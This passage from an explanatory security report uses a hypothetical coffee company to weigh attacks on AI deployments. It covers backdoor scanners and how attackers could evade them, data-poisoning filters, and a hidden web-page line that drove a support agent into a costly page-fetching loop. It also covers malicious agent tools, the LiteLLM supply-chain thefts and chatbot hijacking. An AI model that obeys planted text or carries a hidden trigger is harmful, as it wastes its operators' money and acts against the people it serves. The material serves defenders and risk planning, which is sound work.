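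For data, companies can run a filter over the examples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tried four models built to flag unsafe content on their directly poisoned records:

| Filter | Web: poisoned records caught | Web: clean records flagged | Shop: poisoned records caught | Shop: clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
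| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

On a shop dataset with 4,000 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, the last filter would catch about eight of the poisoned records and throw out about 2,070 clean ones, because it flags addresses and card numbers, which are common in ordinary shop records. AprielGuard did better on records that contained planted instructions, catching 69 percent of the web cases without a false alarm, but enough poisoned records remained to plant the backdoor.

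These filters look for text that is dangerous in itself, but a poisoned ticket is dangerous because of its pattern. The coffee company could search for that pattern by listing the phrases that appear in at least 50 tickets and nearly always go with one label. Someone would have to read the list, because legitimate phrases such as "money back" would also be near the top. An odd phrase from a handful of senders, always labelled "refunds", would stand out. The search would miss a backdoor already in the downloaded base model.

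### Searching a model for its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* a scanner for models whose files the user has. It needs no examples of the trigger. The scanner relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, 510 times with different settings, and collects whatever text the model produces.
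2. It looks for strings that recur in that text.
3. It scores each string on how the model reacts to it. With a real trigger in the input, the trigger's tokens attract little attention from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less varied, and it departs from the model's usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or scored too low.

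The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because an inexact version can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train a model to respond only to the full phrase, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge would make their task harder.

The last step is less general than the others. The search for the trigger requires no assumptions about the attacker's aim, but the final verdict depends on testing for the right kind of harm. For fixed replies, the researchers measured how similar the answers became, and for insecure code, they counted security flaws. Catching a model that leaks addresses would require a score for leaks.

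Triggers are harder to find when they are a way of talking about a subject, because there is no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so it doesn't show how well the full scanner would perform.

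The coffee company's sorter is easier to check for a hidden trigger than a chatbot because it has only three possible answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that older search methods may work on models with few outputs but struggle with models that can output a full vocabulary. The company could insert each of 10,000 phrases from its tickets into 20 neutral messages and see which phrases change the label. The 200,000 runs would be affordable because the model is small. The company can't run the scanner on its hosted Claude assistant because it doesn't have the weights.

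### Reading signals inside the model

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which a simple classifier used this activity to detect that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The classifier's training didn't include the trigger, but it had a more than 99 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen normal one, a measure called AUROC.

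That figure comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. The review warns that a different model family, or an attacker who trains the backdoor against a known detector, may not leave the same signal. A related tool, Watch the Weights, compares a model's activity on each task with a record of normal activity. When Boisvert and colleagues tested it, it caught every poisoned case but also flagged 97 percent of the harmless shop tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so its alarms were useless. This happened because the record of normal activity came from data that differed too much from the real tasks.

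*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, and the researchers had to switch off other features to suppress the language switch. They also used the known trigger to find the features, so their method suits an investigator who already has a suspicious phrase better than a company checking a newly downloaded model.

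### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described here. Two of the 47 models in Microsoft's scanner test came from Hugging Face, and both have the word "backdoor" in their names. Microsoft has not seen an attacker use Lazarus. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that no analyst or survey source it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. It also mentions that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the model repository then at the top of Hugging Face's trending list, but that is malicious code, not poisoned weights.

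The clearest real cases predate LLM assistants and came through user feedback. In 2018 Elie Bursztein of Google described at least four large attempts by spammers to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users got it to post abuse, some of it picked up from conversations. The companies noticed because the effects appeared without a hidden trigger. There is no comparable public case of an attacker secretly planting a trigger in an LLM's weights and then using it to do damage.

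Such attacks may be rare because attackers have easier and more reliable options. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to get data into someone else's training set or persuade people to download a model, hope that the backdoor survives further training, and then get the trigger in front of a system that can do something valuable. An attacker who wants a refund from the coffee company can instead email its assistant today, and someone with a popular Hugging Face account can put malware in a model's files and infect the first person who loads them.

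The other explanation is that attacks go unseen. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, argues that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, because victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. A backdoor can easily go unseen because it has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain well why so few backdoors planted by criminals are known. If criminals were planting many, some would be clumsy, and the imprecision that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured means that ordinary users would sometimes set them off by accident. Researchers do catch malware in model files, so people are looking for at least that kind of attack. Backdoors planted by criminals who want money quickly are therefore more likely to be rare than well hidden. This inference is much weaker for a patient attacker, such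 as an intelligence service, who might plant a few careful backdoors and keep them for years.

These attacks may not stay rare either. ITPro reports that Microsoft, in a blog post, credited an AI coding agent with discovering most of the Lazarus technique by itself, so attackers may soon need less expertise.

A large scan of public models would help show how common backdoors are. If Microsoft's scanner found no backdoors in 1,000 popular models, and it detected them as reliably as it did in the fixed-reply test, then probably fewer than one in 300 popular models contain a backdoor of that kind. Triggers that depend on a topic or a date would need a different test.

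## Finding the cause during an incident

Someone at the coffee company will notice a symptom before anyone knows the cause. A jump in the bill may come from a thief or a bug, and a refund nobody requested may come from a hostile email or an ordinary mistake by the model.

Whatever the cause turns out to be, it makes sense to copy the logs somewhere safe, because an intruder may delete them. In October 2026 an attacker broke into the release system of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, and used an engineer's account to erase build records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It also makes sense to limit the loss in a way that is easy to undo, such as lowering the spending limit or switching off the refund tool. When a theft is costing thousands of dollars an hour, revoking the key comes first.

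### A jump in the bill

The most useful record is the provider's count of calls, compared with the company's own count of the calls its software sent.

1. Compare the two counts for the same key and day. If the provider counted many more calls, someone else is probably using the key, and unfamiliar addresses, models or regions would support that. A difference of a few calls may only be automatic retries that the software didn't record.
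2. If the counts agree, look at the calls per conversation. An ordinary question takes two. Dozens suggest a runaway agent, and someone should read the text it received just before it started repeating itself.
3. If there are simply more conversations, read a sample and compare the number with orders. Real growth brings more questions about coffee machines. Deliberate bill inflation brings conversations that serve no customer.
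4. If none of these has changed, check which model answered, its price and how much of the input came from the cache.

The first comparison also catches a thief who has broken into the company's own server and sends requests from its expected network address.

The last check, whether caching still works, is easy to forget because nothing seems wrong when it fails. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in two versions of LiteLLM that broke caching for people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through Amazon Bedrock. Reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, while writing one costs at least 25 percent more than normal. For the customers who reported the fault, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and daily spending doubled or tripled, though the replies were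 still correct. A customer who suspected theft and replaced the key would have kept overpaying.

### An action nobody asked for

Suppose the assistant appears to have refunded an order that the customer never complained about. The company can check four records, starting with the quickest:

| Record to check | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The refund log | If the assistant's credential didn't issue the refund, the model probably had nothing to do with it |
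| The provider's copy of the model's reply and the copy the agent received | If they differ, something in between, such as a relay, altered the reply |
| Everything the model read in that conversation, including notes from earlier sessions | If some of the text asks for a refund, the cause is probably prompt injection |
| Repeat runs of the same input, with parts removed and on another model | An action that depends on one odd phrase, and that other models don't take, suggests a backdoor. An occasional action with no pattern suggests ordinary error |

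Fu and colleagues recorded both copies of the reply in their experiments, along with the action the agent took. The coffee company can skip this check because it calls Anthropic directly. Someone who buys resold access usually can't do the check, because the provider's log belongs to another account, but they can stop using the relay and send the same request directly to the provider.

A prompt injection and a backdoor can both depend on text in the input, but injected text reads as an instruction, while a backdoor's trigger may look harmless.

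Repeat runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model makes a mistake or an injection succeeds once in 200 runs, 20 repeats have only about a 10 percent chance of reproducing it. Finding the text containing the refund request is therefore better evidence than reproducing the refund. Searching for a backdoor should come last because it takes the most work and confirmed cases are rare.

### Wrong answers to certain inputs

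If the assistant starts giving wrong descaling advice for one machine, the likely causes are a changed model or a bad document. Poisoning is a much less common cause.

The company should first check its log to see whether the model version changed around the time the errors began. *The Model Migration That Broke Your Prompt Cache Without Warning* (2026), a programmer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that many teams request a model by a general name ending in "latest" instead of a dated version, so the provider can put a new model behind that name without any change on the team's side that would prompt a review. The log therefore has to record the version that answered, not just the name in the company's settings. Running the failing questions on the old version, if it is still available, shows whether the new version caused the errors.

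The next record to check is the list of documents the model received before each wrong answer. If the same help page appears every time, the company can remove it and ask the same questions again. The page's edit history may show whether an outsider planted the error or an employee made a typo.

If the assistant's answers are still wrong, the cause may be in the model's training, which the company would have to report to Anthropic. The company can investigate its own sorter much further. An engineer can run the misfiled messages through an earlier saved copy, check that the downloaded base file matches the publisher's fingerprint, and find the training tickets that resemble those messages. Wrong labels don't prove an attack, because a tired employee who mislabelled 200 tickets would have the same effect. If one employee entered all the wrong labels, carelessness is the likelier cause, while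 an odd phrase repeated by a few senders is more suspicious.

### One incident on the support assistant

Suppose the coffee company discovers one morning that it spent $230 on its assistant the day before, three times the usual amount. Much of the extra spending happened at night. The manager has been reading about stolen keys and wants to revoke the company's key at once. An engineer first looks at the log, of which these are a few invented lines:

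| Time | Sent from | Conversation | Call | Input tokens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Company server | 8841 | 1 | 2,500 | Request to open a web page |
| 02:14:12 | Company server | 8841 | 2 | 5,100 | Request to open a web page |
| 02:14:18 | Company server | 8841 | 3 | 7,700 | Request to open a web page |
| 02:14:40 | Company server | 8842 | 1 | 2,500 | Request to open a web page |
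| 02:14:45 | Company server | 8842 | 2 | 5,100 | Answer to the customer |
| 02:21:33 | Company server | 8841 | 60 | 155,900 | Request to open a web page |

The provider and the company's own software both counted 4,480 calls that day. If a thief had been using the key, the provider's count would have been higher. Revoking the key would have interrupted support without fixing the problem.

The engineer's next guess is a bug that makes the agent repeat itself. Conversation 8841 fits, since it ran until it reached the software's limit of 60 calls. Each call resent everything before it plus another page, so the input grew by 2,600 tokens each time. The conversation used about 4.75 million input tokens and cost $19, as much as 500 ordinary questions. Eight conversations did the same, which accounts for the extra $153.

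But the software hadn't changed for a month, and conversation 8842 ended normally after two calls. The saved input shows that in all eight, the customer had asked about a part from the same shop, and the shop's page contained a hidden line telling AI readers that the full answer was on the next page. The next page had the same line. When the engineer runs the conversation again without that line, the assistant answers after two calls.

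The cause was prompt injection, although the only symptom was on the bill. The coffee company can't tell from the log why the shop added the line. The shop's owner may have wanted to waste the time of bots that copy the site, and may never have heard of the company. The company can block the site, strip hidden text from pages and stop each conversation after ten calls instead of 60. With that limit, the eight conversations would have cost less than $5 in total.

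Professional investigators can also guess wrong at first. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched flaw. Two days later it published a different explanation, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises. In May someone had put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked that one. LiteLLM (2026) left its earlier updates online with a note that some of their assumptions were wrong.

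### The malicious releases of LiteLLM

The October attack was the second of this kind on LiteLLM in a year. Companies use LiteLLM to reach many providers' models through one connection, so the computers that run it often hold several providers' keys. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and environment variables, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

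HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that both compromised versions of LiteLLM ran the malicious code when a program loaded the gateway component. One version also ran it every time Python started, even for an unrelated program. LiteLLM believes the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner it used in its automated builds, which criminals had tampered with earlier that month.

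The LiteLLM attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. The attacker put malware into ordinary software and stole credentials, without altering a model or tricking one with text. Victims therefore had to deal with both malware and stolen access. They would have been slow to discover the attack from their bills. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that it came to light when the package crashed inside a code editor.

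In those 40 minutes, attackers took secrets from 434,000 automated build pipelines, potentially gaining access to more than 2,500 organisations, according to findings by the security firm CloudSEK reported in Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). These figures cover what the malware copied and don't show how much of it anyone used. Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, reports that Wiz saw attackers checking stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours. Attackers began testing AWS credentials for access to AI models about four and a half hours after the October release.

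The thieves did more than sell model access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the group behind the March attacks made money from the credentials through partnerships with ransomware and data-theft gangs. A victim that checked only its AI bill could have missed the more serious intrusion.

A company's exposure depended partly on how it installed the software. In March, LiteLLM's official image (a package containing the program and everything it needs) was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. In October, the attacker also published malicious images, including the one labelled "latest". A company that stayed on an exact, older version would have avoided both attacks, but it would have to update the version itself to get security fixes.

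### Taking keys through an agent

An attacker can also steal an AI application's credentials through the application itself. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) describes a flaw in LangChain, a popular library for building such applications. When the library rebuilt data it had saved as text, it recognised its own objects by a special marker but didn't check whether the marker had come from outside. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to shape the model's output so that the library treated it as a trusted object and, under the default setting at the time, read secrets from the environment. The developers fixed the flaw and turned that setting off.

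*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool installed for an agent inherits the agent's access to files on the user's computer. The paper lists 13 kinds of harm a malicious tool can do, including collecting API keys, using them to make large numbers of requests, and planting false records in the agent's memory. One tool could therefore both steal access and influence the agent's later answers. The researchers got commercial coding models to write malicious tools for one to three cents each on average. Existing scanners missed many of these tools and flagged many harmless ones.

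Google has seen malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. Google also says that even a legitimate add-on can expose credentials to prompt injection if it handles them insecurely.

An investigator who discovers that a key was stolen therefore has to find out how it leaked. The provider's log shows how the thief used the key, but evidence of the leak may appear only in the agent's conversations or the list of installed tools. If an attacker persuaded the coffee company's assistant to reveal its key, as happened at METR, a replacement key stored in the same place would be just as easy to steal.

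### Support chatbots used as free coding models

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how strangers used Pepper, Chipotle's support chatbot, to write code. Developers noticed in March that it could do this. One worked out how the chat page communicated with Chipotle's servers and built a program that let other software use Pepper as its AI model. That inspired another developer to build ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed its system to stop this.

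Two lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo doubted that using a free public chatbot in this way was criminal hacking. One compared it to taking too many free samples. The other thought that Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use but that the company's costs had hardly changed. She saw more legal risk in the project's instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots.

The costs can be much higher when someone automates the requests on a large scale. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes an attack on the chat assistant for the company's documentation. On 12 April 2026 traffic rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate the inference would have cost more than $10,000 a day, or roughly half a cent per request. Limiting requests from each internet address didn't help because the traffic came through many home connections.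 Vercel says it returned traffic to normal within 24 hours by checking every request for signs of automation. Vercel sells that checking service, so it has an interest in presenting simpler limits as inadequate.

At 1,300 requests a minute, misuse of the coffee company's public chat box would cost about $22,000 a day, even if the assistant opened no pages. The provider's call count would match the company's own, and every call would come from the company's server with the right key. The increase could look like the effect of a successful advertising campaign until someone read the conversations and found requests for Python code. Help Net Security quotes Google as treating this as a lesser form of theft than LLMjacking. The remedy also differs, because replacing the key wouldn't stop people who never had it.

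### Containing the damage and recovering

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small company that already knows the cause.

| Cause | How to stop the loss | Time needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Revoke it at the provider | Minutes | The bill, and the leak that exposed the key |
| Prompt injection | Switch off the affected tools and remove the text | Minutes to hours | The model's weakness to other hostile text |
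| Altered replies from a relay | Stop using the relay | Minutes | Any commands the agent ran, and any secrets the relay saw |
| Malicious package | Disconnect the computer, rebuild it, then replace its credentials | Hours to days | Whatever the attacker copied |
| Hijacked chatbot | Block automated requests | Hours | A public chat box that others can try to misuse |
| Poisoned model | Take it out of service | Minutes, but days or weeks to replace it | Past decisions based on its output |

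Revoking a key takes minutes, but someone has to know the key exists and actually revoke it. After the March theft from LiteLLM's users, a large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had changed its secrets long ago. According to Xakep, Beaumont checked and found that nearly all the secrets still worked.

If malware took the key, the company has to clean the computer before installing a new key, because the malware could send that one to the attacker too. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that victims of the October release had to avoid starting Python, even to uninstall the package, because each start ran the malware again. LiteLLM advised them to delete the malicious files directly, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment.

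Getting the money back takes longer. In October an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, and took customers' stored settings, including AI keys. Railway removed the intruder a day later, but the stolen keys led to an estimated $740,000 of unauthorised use. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that AWS and Google had begun refunds, while OpenAI was reviewing claims individually and Anthropic was still in discussions. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, refused refunds under its terms. Railway promised to cover losses that the providers didn't refund. Customers of a smaller host might not get that protection. Zeabur, another platform attacked that autumn, announced that it would close because of the incident, Infobae reports.

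After a prompt injection, the coffee company would have to find every conversation in which the assistant read the injected text, reverse any refunds it triggered, clear the assistant's saved notes and notify the customers whose details leaked. The refund tool should stay off until ordinary software rules limit what it can do.

A poisoned sorter takes the longest to investigate. The company can return to an older copy or have employees sort messages by hand while it trains a replacement, but the older copy may have the same backdoor if it used the same base model or tickets. The company also has to review past decisions, because some customers may still be waiting for a repair after the sorter filed their complaints as refund requests. At 2,000 messages a day, three months of use means 180,000 messages. A clean sorter, built from a different base model and trained on checked tickets, could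 process them again cheaply, and employees would then read only the messages the two sorters classified differently. If those were 1 percent of the total, employees would have 1,800 messages to read, which would take about 15 hours at half a minute each.

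## Deciding where to spend effort

A small company can't prepare equally for every attack on its key, its agent and its models. To choose, it needs to know how often each kind of attack happens and how much it costs. Several large studies from 2026 give figures on both, but each measures something different.

### How often each attack happens

CrowdStrike comes closest to counting attacks on AI systems, because it classifies the activity it sees on its customers' systems using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. According to Shivam, techniques for gaining access to a model made up 16 percent of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed from July 2025 to June 2026, and techniques for doing damage made up 8 percent. Cost harvesting was the most common damage technique.

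The 16 percent is a share of the techniques CrowdStrike observed, not the share of attacks on AI that are theft. One intrusion can use several techniques, so CrowdStrike's May 2026 case could add to both figures. The access category is also wider than theft, since one of MITRE's entries in it describes an attacker with legitimate access. Nor does the share give the number of attacks, since 16 percent could be eight observations out of 50 or 800 out of 5,000.

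In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025, to generate commands that steal credentials and cryptocurrency. This count covers only one kind of prompt injection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which a credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT checked infected computers for AI command-line tools and prompted them to search for GitHub tokens. The attacker already had malware on the machine, so a filter on incoming email or web pages would not have helped. CrowdStrike's count may therefore be of little use to the coffee company in judging the risk from hostile messages to its support address.

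IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21 percent had a breach of AI systems, training data or infrastructure, up from 13 percent a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the 21 percent is not the chance that any given company will have a breach of this kind.

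In an appendix to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against treating an attack's share of recorded breaches as a company's chance of suffering it. Ransomware was present in 48 percent of the breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48 percent chance of ransomware. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, the record was good enough, and the case reached one of Verizon's contributors.

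Verizon's data is the largest of these collections but the least useful for comparing the three threats. Its classification has seven broad kinds of action, such as hacking, malware and error, none specific to AI. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data, so running up $80,000 on a stolen key would not count if the thief never sees the victim's data.

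These figures are also somewhat old. Verizon's data ends in October 2025, IBM's in February 2026 and CrowdStrike's in June 2026, so none of them include the break-ins at AI hosting platforms or the second attack on LiteLLM, which happened in the autumn.

### Why the counts don't rank the threats

CrowdStrike's data covers only its own customers. It sells them protection, and this influences which attacks it looks for and publicises, though it doesn't make the figures false. The small firms that complained publicly about large Google bills may not be customers of any such company, so its counts may miss them. CrowdStrike also widened its 2026 study from intrusions carried out by hand to include automated attacks, so comparing its totals with those of earlier years is risky. IBM sells security products too. Verizon has less of this problem because it combines data from almost a hundred contributors,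 including police forces and insurers, but it still depends on what they see.

A more serious bias arises because some attacks are easier for victims to notice than others. Stolen access eventually shows up on a bill, while a successful prompt injection may produce only an odd refund, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Suppose each threat affected 100 companies last year, and 50 theft victims, 10 injection victims and 1 poisoning victim noticed and reported it. The reports would make theft look 50 times as common as poisoning, even though the two were equally common. Correcting the count would require knowing what share of victims notice each attack, which nobody knows.

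The evidence on poisoning is biased in the other direction. Most of it comes from laboratories, where researchers choose the model, control the training data and tend to publish attacks that work. These experiments are good evidence of what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how many have tried. The same is partly true of prompt injection, which has many laboratory tests but few confirmed losses.

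According to Baker Donelson, the companies in IBM's study took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach. Any count of the past year's attacks therefore misses those that victims haven't yet discovered, and it probably misses a larger share of the attacks that are hard to notice.

### What one incident costs

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average loss of $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. Baker Donelson also lists data poisoning among the most expensive types of AI incident.

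These averages rest on few cases. If 21 percent of 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, that is about 126 organisations, and only some of those breaches involved prompt injection. A few very expensive incidents could account for the whole difference between $5.89 million and $4.99 million.

Insurance claims suggest a very different typical loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on about 38,000 paid cyber insurance claims in the United States between 2019 and October 2025. Half of the losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000, and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $5 million. The median was $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million, $96,000 for mid-sized companies and $283,000 for large ones. Verizon treats these as minimum figures because policies don't cover every loss.

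IBM's average is about 60 times Verizon's median, partly because IBM counts lost business. Much of the gap exists because a few enormous losses raise an average far more than a median. Verizon says the average of its own data would be in the seven figures, but deliberately doesn't publish that figure.

Using the wrong figure can badly distort a budget. If the coffee company assumed a 3 percent yearly chance of a prompt injection and put the loss at IBM's $5.89 million, it would expect to lose about $177,000 a year through an assistant that costs less than $28,000 a year to run.

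### Expected loss at three companies

Insurers estimate expected yearly loss by multiplying frequency by severity. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. For example, a 2 percent chance each year of losing $40,000 is an expected loss of $800 a year.

Chubb's figures also imply that a small company's yearly chance of a serious loss from one particular attack on its AI is probably a few percent at most. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's large customers made about 10 claims per 100 cyber policies in 2025, down from about 15 the year before. Those claims cover every kind of cyber incident.

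Take three companies. A language school has a plain chatbot that answers questions about its courses and can't do anything else. The coffee company has its assistant and its ticket sorter. A software company fine-tunes downloaded models and sells them to hospitals, which use them to sort patients' letters. Every input below is a guess, chosen to show the method:

| Company | Stolen access | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
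|---|---|---|---|
| Language school | 2% × $40,000 = $800 | 10% × $500 = $50 | 0.01% × $20,000 = $2 |
| Coffee company | 2% × $40,000 = $800 | 3% × $40,000 = $1,200 | 0.1% × $10,000 = $10 |
| Software company | 2% × $100,000 = $2,000 | 3% × $10,000 = $300 | 0.1% × $1,000,000 = $1,000 |

The $40,000 figure for stolen access is between the $14,000 and $82,000 bills of the small victims described earlier, and the software company's figure is higher because its quotas are larger. Prompt injection costs the school little because the worst result is an embarrassing answer, and at the software company it can only cause a misfiled letter. A poisoned model would cost the software company far more because the company would have to retrain it, warn every hospital and probably compensate some of them.

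On these guesses, stolen access comes first for the school and the software company, and prompt injection comes first for the coffee company. The guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the useful test is to change one input at a time by that much:

| Company | First threat | Tenfold changes that put another threat first |
|---|---|---|
| Language school | Stolen access | None |
| Coffee company | Prompt injection | Theft ten times as common, or injection a tenth as common or as costly: stolen access |
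| Software company | Stolen access | Poisoning ten times as common, or theft a tenth as common: poisoning. Injection ten times as common: prompt injection |

The school can stop here, because no single error of that size changes its answer. For the coffee company, the order of priorities depends mostly on what an injection would cost. If it led to a few improper refunds, the loss may be nearer $4,000, and theft comes first. If customer records leaked, $40,000 is probably too low. That estimate is close to Verizon's median for small companies, but the formula uses an average, and Chubb's average claim from a small or medium-sized company was about $142,000 in 2025. Using Chubb's figure raises the expected loss from injection to about $4,300 a year, more than five times the loss from theft.

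For poisoning, a factor of ten is too small to cover the uncertainty. There are almost no confirmed criminal cases, so we can't tell whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Even if poisoning were 100 times as common as the table assumes, the coffee company's expected loss would be only $1,000 a year, a little less than from prompt injection, because its sorter doesn't make any very valuable decisions. For the software company, the expected loss would be $100,000 if poisoning were 100 times as common and $10 if it were 100 times less common, so no ranking of that company's threats is very reliable.

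### The case for fixing stolen access first

The expected loss shows how big a problem is, but a budget should depend on how much each dollar spent reduces that loss. Defending against stolen access has a clear advantage by this measure. In minutes, the coffee company can set a monthly limit of $3,000 that its provider enforces. A theft can then cost at most $3,000 in a month, and the expected loss falls from $800 a year to about $60 if the company notices the theft within that month.

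For comparison, suppose a developer needs two weeks, at a cost of $8,000, to write rules that restrict the assistant's tools, and that these rules cut the loss from an injection from $40,000 to $4,000. The company would save about $1,080 a year, so the work would take more than seven years to pay for itself. Using Chubb's average loss instead, it would take about two years.

Protecting credentials also helps against attacks that have nothing to do with AI. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that intruders got in through identity problems, such as stolen logins or employees tricked over the phone, in 83 percent of the cloud incidents that Google's teams handled in the second half of 2025. Intruders targeted data in 73 percent of those incidents, so the measures that keep a thief from running models can also protect customer records. Mandiant, which spent more than 500,000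 hours on investigations in 2025, says that the vast majority of successful intrusions came from basic human and system failures, and it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

IBM's data seems to support this too. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for their AI systems, but only 40 percent of the whole sample reported using such controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, 32 percent of the organisations without controls had an AI-related breach, against about 4 percent of those with them. This doesn't prove that the controls prevented breaches. An organisation may judge its controls more harshly after a breach, and one that uses access controls probably has other good security practices.

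Evidence also suggests that protecting credentials alone is not enough, since attackers can easily steal a well-guarded API key from an unpatched server. In Verizon's breach data, attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches and through credential abuse in only 13 percent. On Google Cloud, flaws in software that customers ran themselves overtook weak or missing credentials as a way in during the second half of 2025.

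### The case for starting with agents

People who would start with agents can accept all of this and still argue that most of the remaining money should go to the assistant, because most of the remaining risk is there. Once the coffee company has its spending limit, theft costs it about $60 a year and prompt injection costs $1,200. The two sides disagree mainly about a company that has only a few days to spend, or that stops once the limit is set.

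The potential harm from prompt injection is also less bounded than the bill a thief can run up with stolen access, and it grows with every tool a company adds. Once the coffee company lets its assistant change delivery addresses, a successful injection can do more harm, even if the attackers are the same. Restricting a tool is much easier before launch than after employees and customers depend on it.

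Defences are weaker as well, since no filter reliably stops injected text. Recovery can be harder too. OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* quotes IBM's researchers, who describe attacks that change how a model responds as "expanding remediation beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". The coffee company can replace a stolen key and carry on, but after an injection it has to decide whether the assistant should still handle refunds.

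The expected-loss sum also leaves out harm to people other than the company. If the assistant reveals a customer's home address to someone she is hiding from, the company might pay nothing, and the loss in the sum would be zero. Stolen access can harm outsiders too, as the fake images in Microsoft's case did, but the buyers could have used many other keys instead of the coffee company's, while its assistant may be the only way to get its customers' addresses.

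The record so far weakens the case for spending on prompt injection defenses. EchoLeak, the best-known injection flaw in a widely used product, has no known victims, while thieves using stolen AI access have run up bills of nearly $1 million in hours. Some of that difference is probably because stolen access is easier to notice, but a defender who explains away every absence of evidence like this could justify spending on anything.

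The stronger case is for a company like the coffee company to set the spending limit and restrict the key first, because that takes an afternoon, and then put most of its remaining effort into the assistant. The language school can stop after the first step. The software company should also start with that step, then keep records of where its models and data came from and test each model for triggers, since a mistake there would reach every hospital it supplies.

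### Replacing the guesses

A company can improve on these guesses with its own evidence. Martin-Vegue ranks a company's own history as the strongest evidence, followed by what outside testers find and whether the company has the controls that failed in other companies' breaches. For stolen access, a company can check whether a key has ever appeared in its code, whether any key runs without a spending limit, and how long it took to replace a key last time. A company that found two exposed keys last year should assume more than a 2 percent chance of theft.

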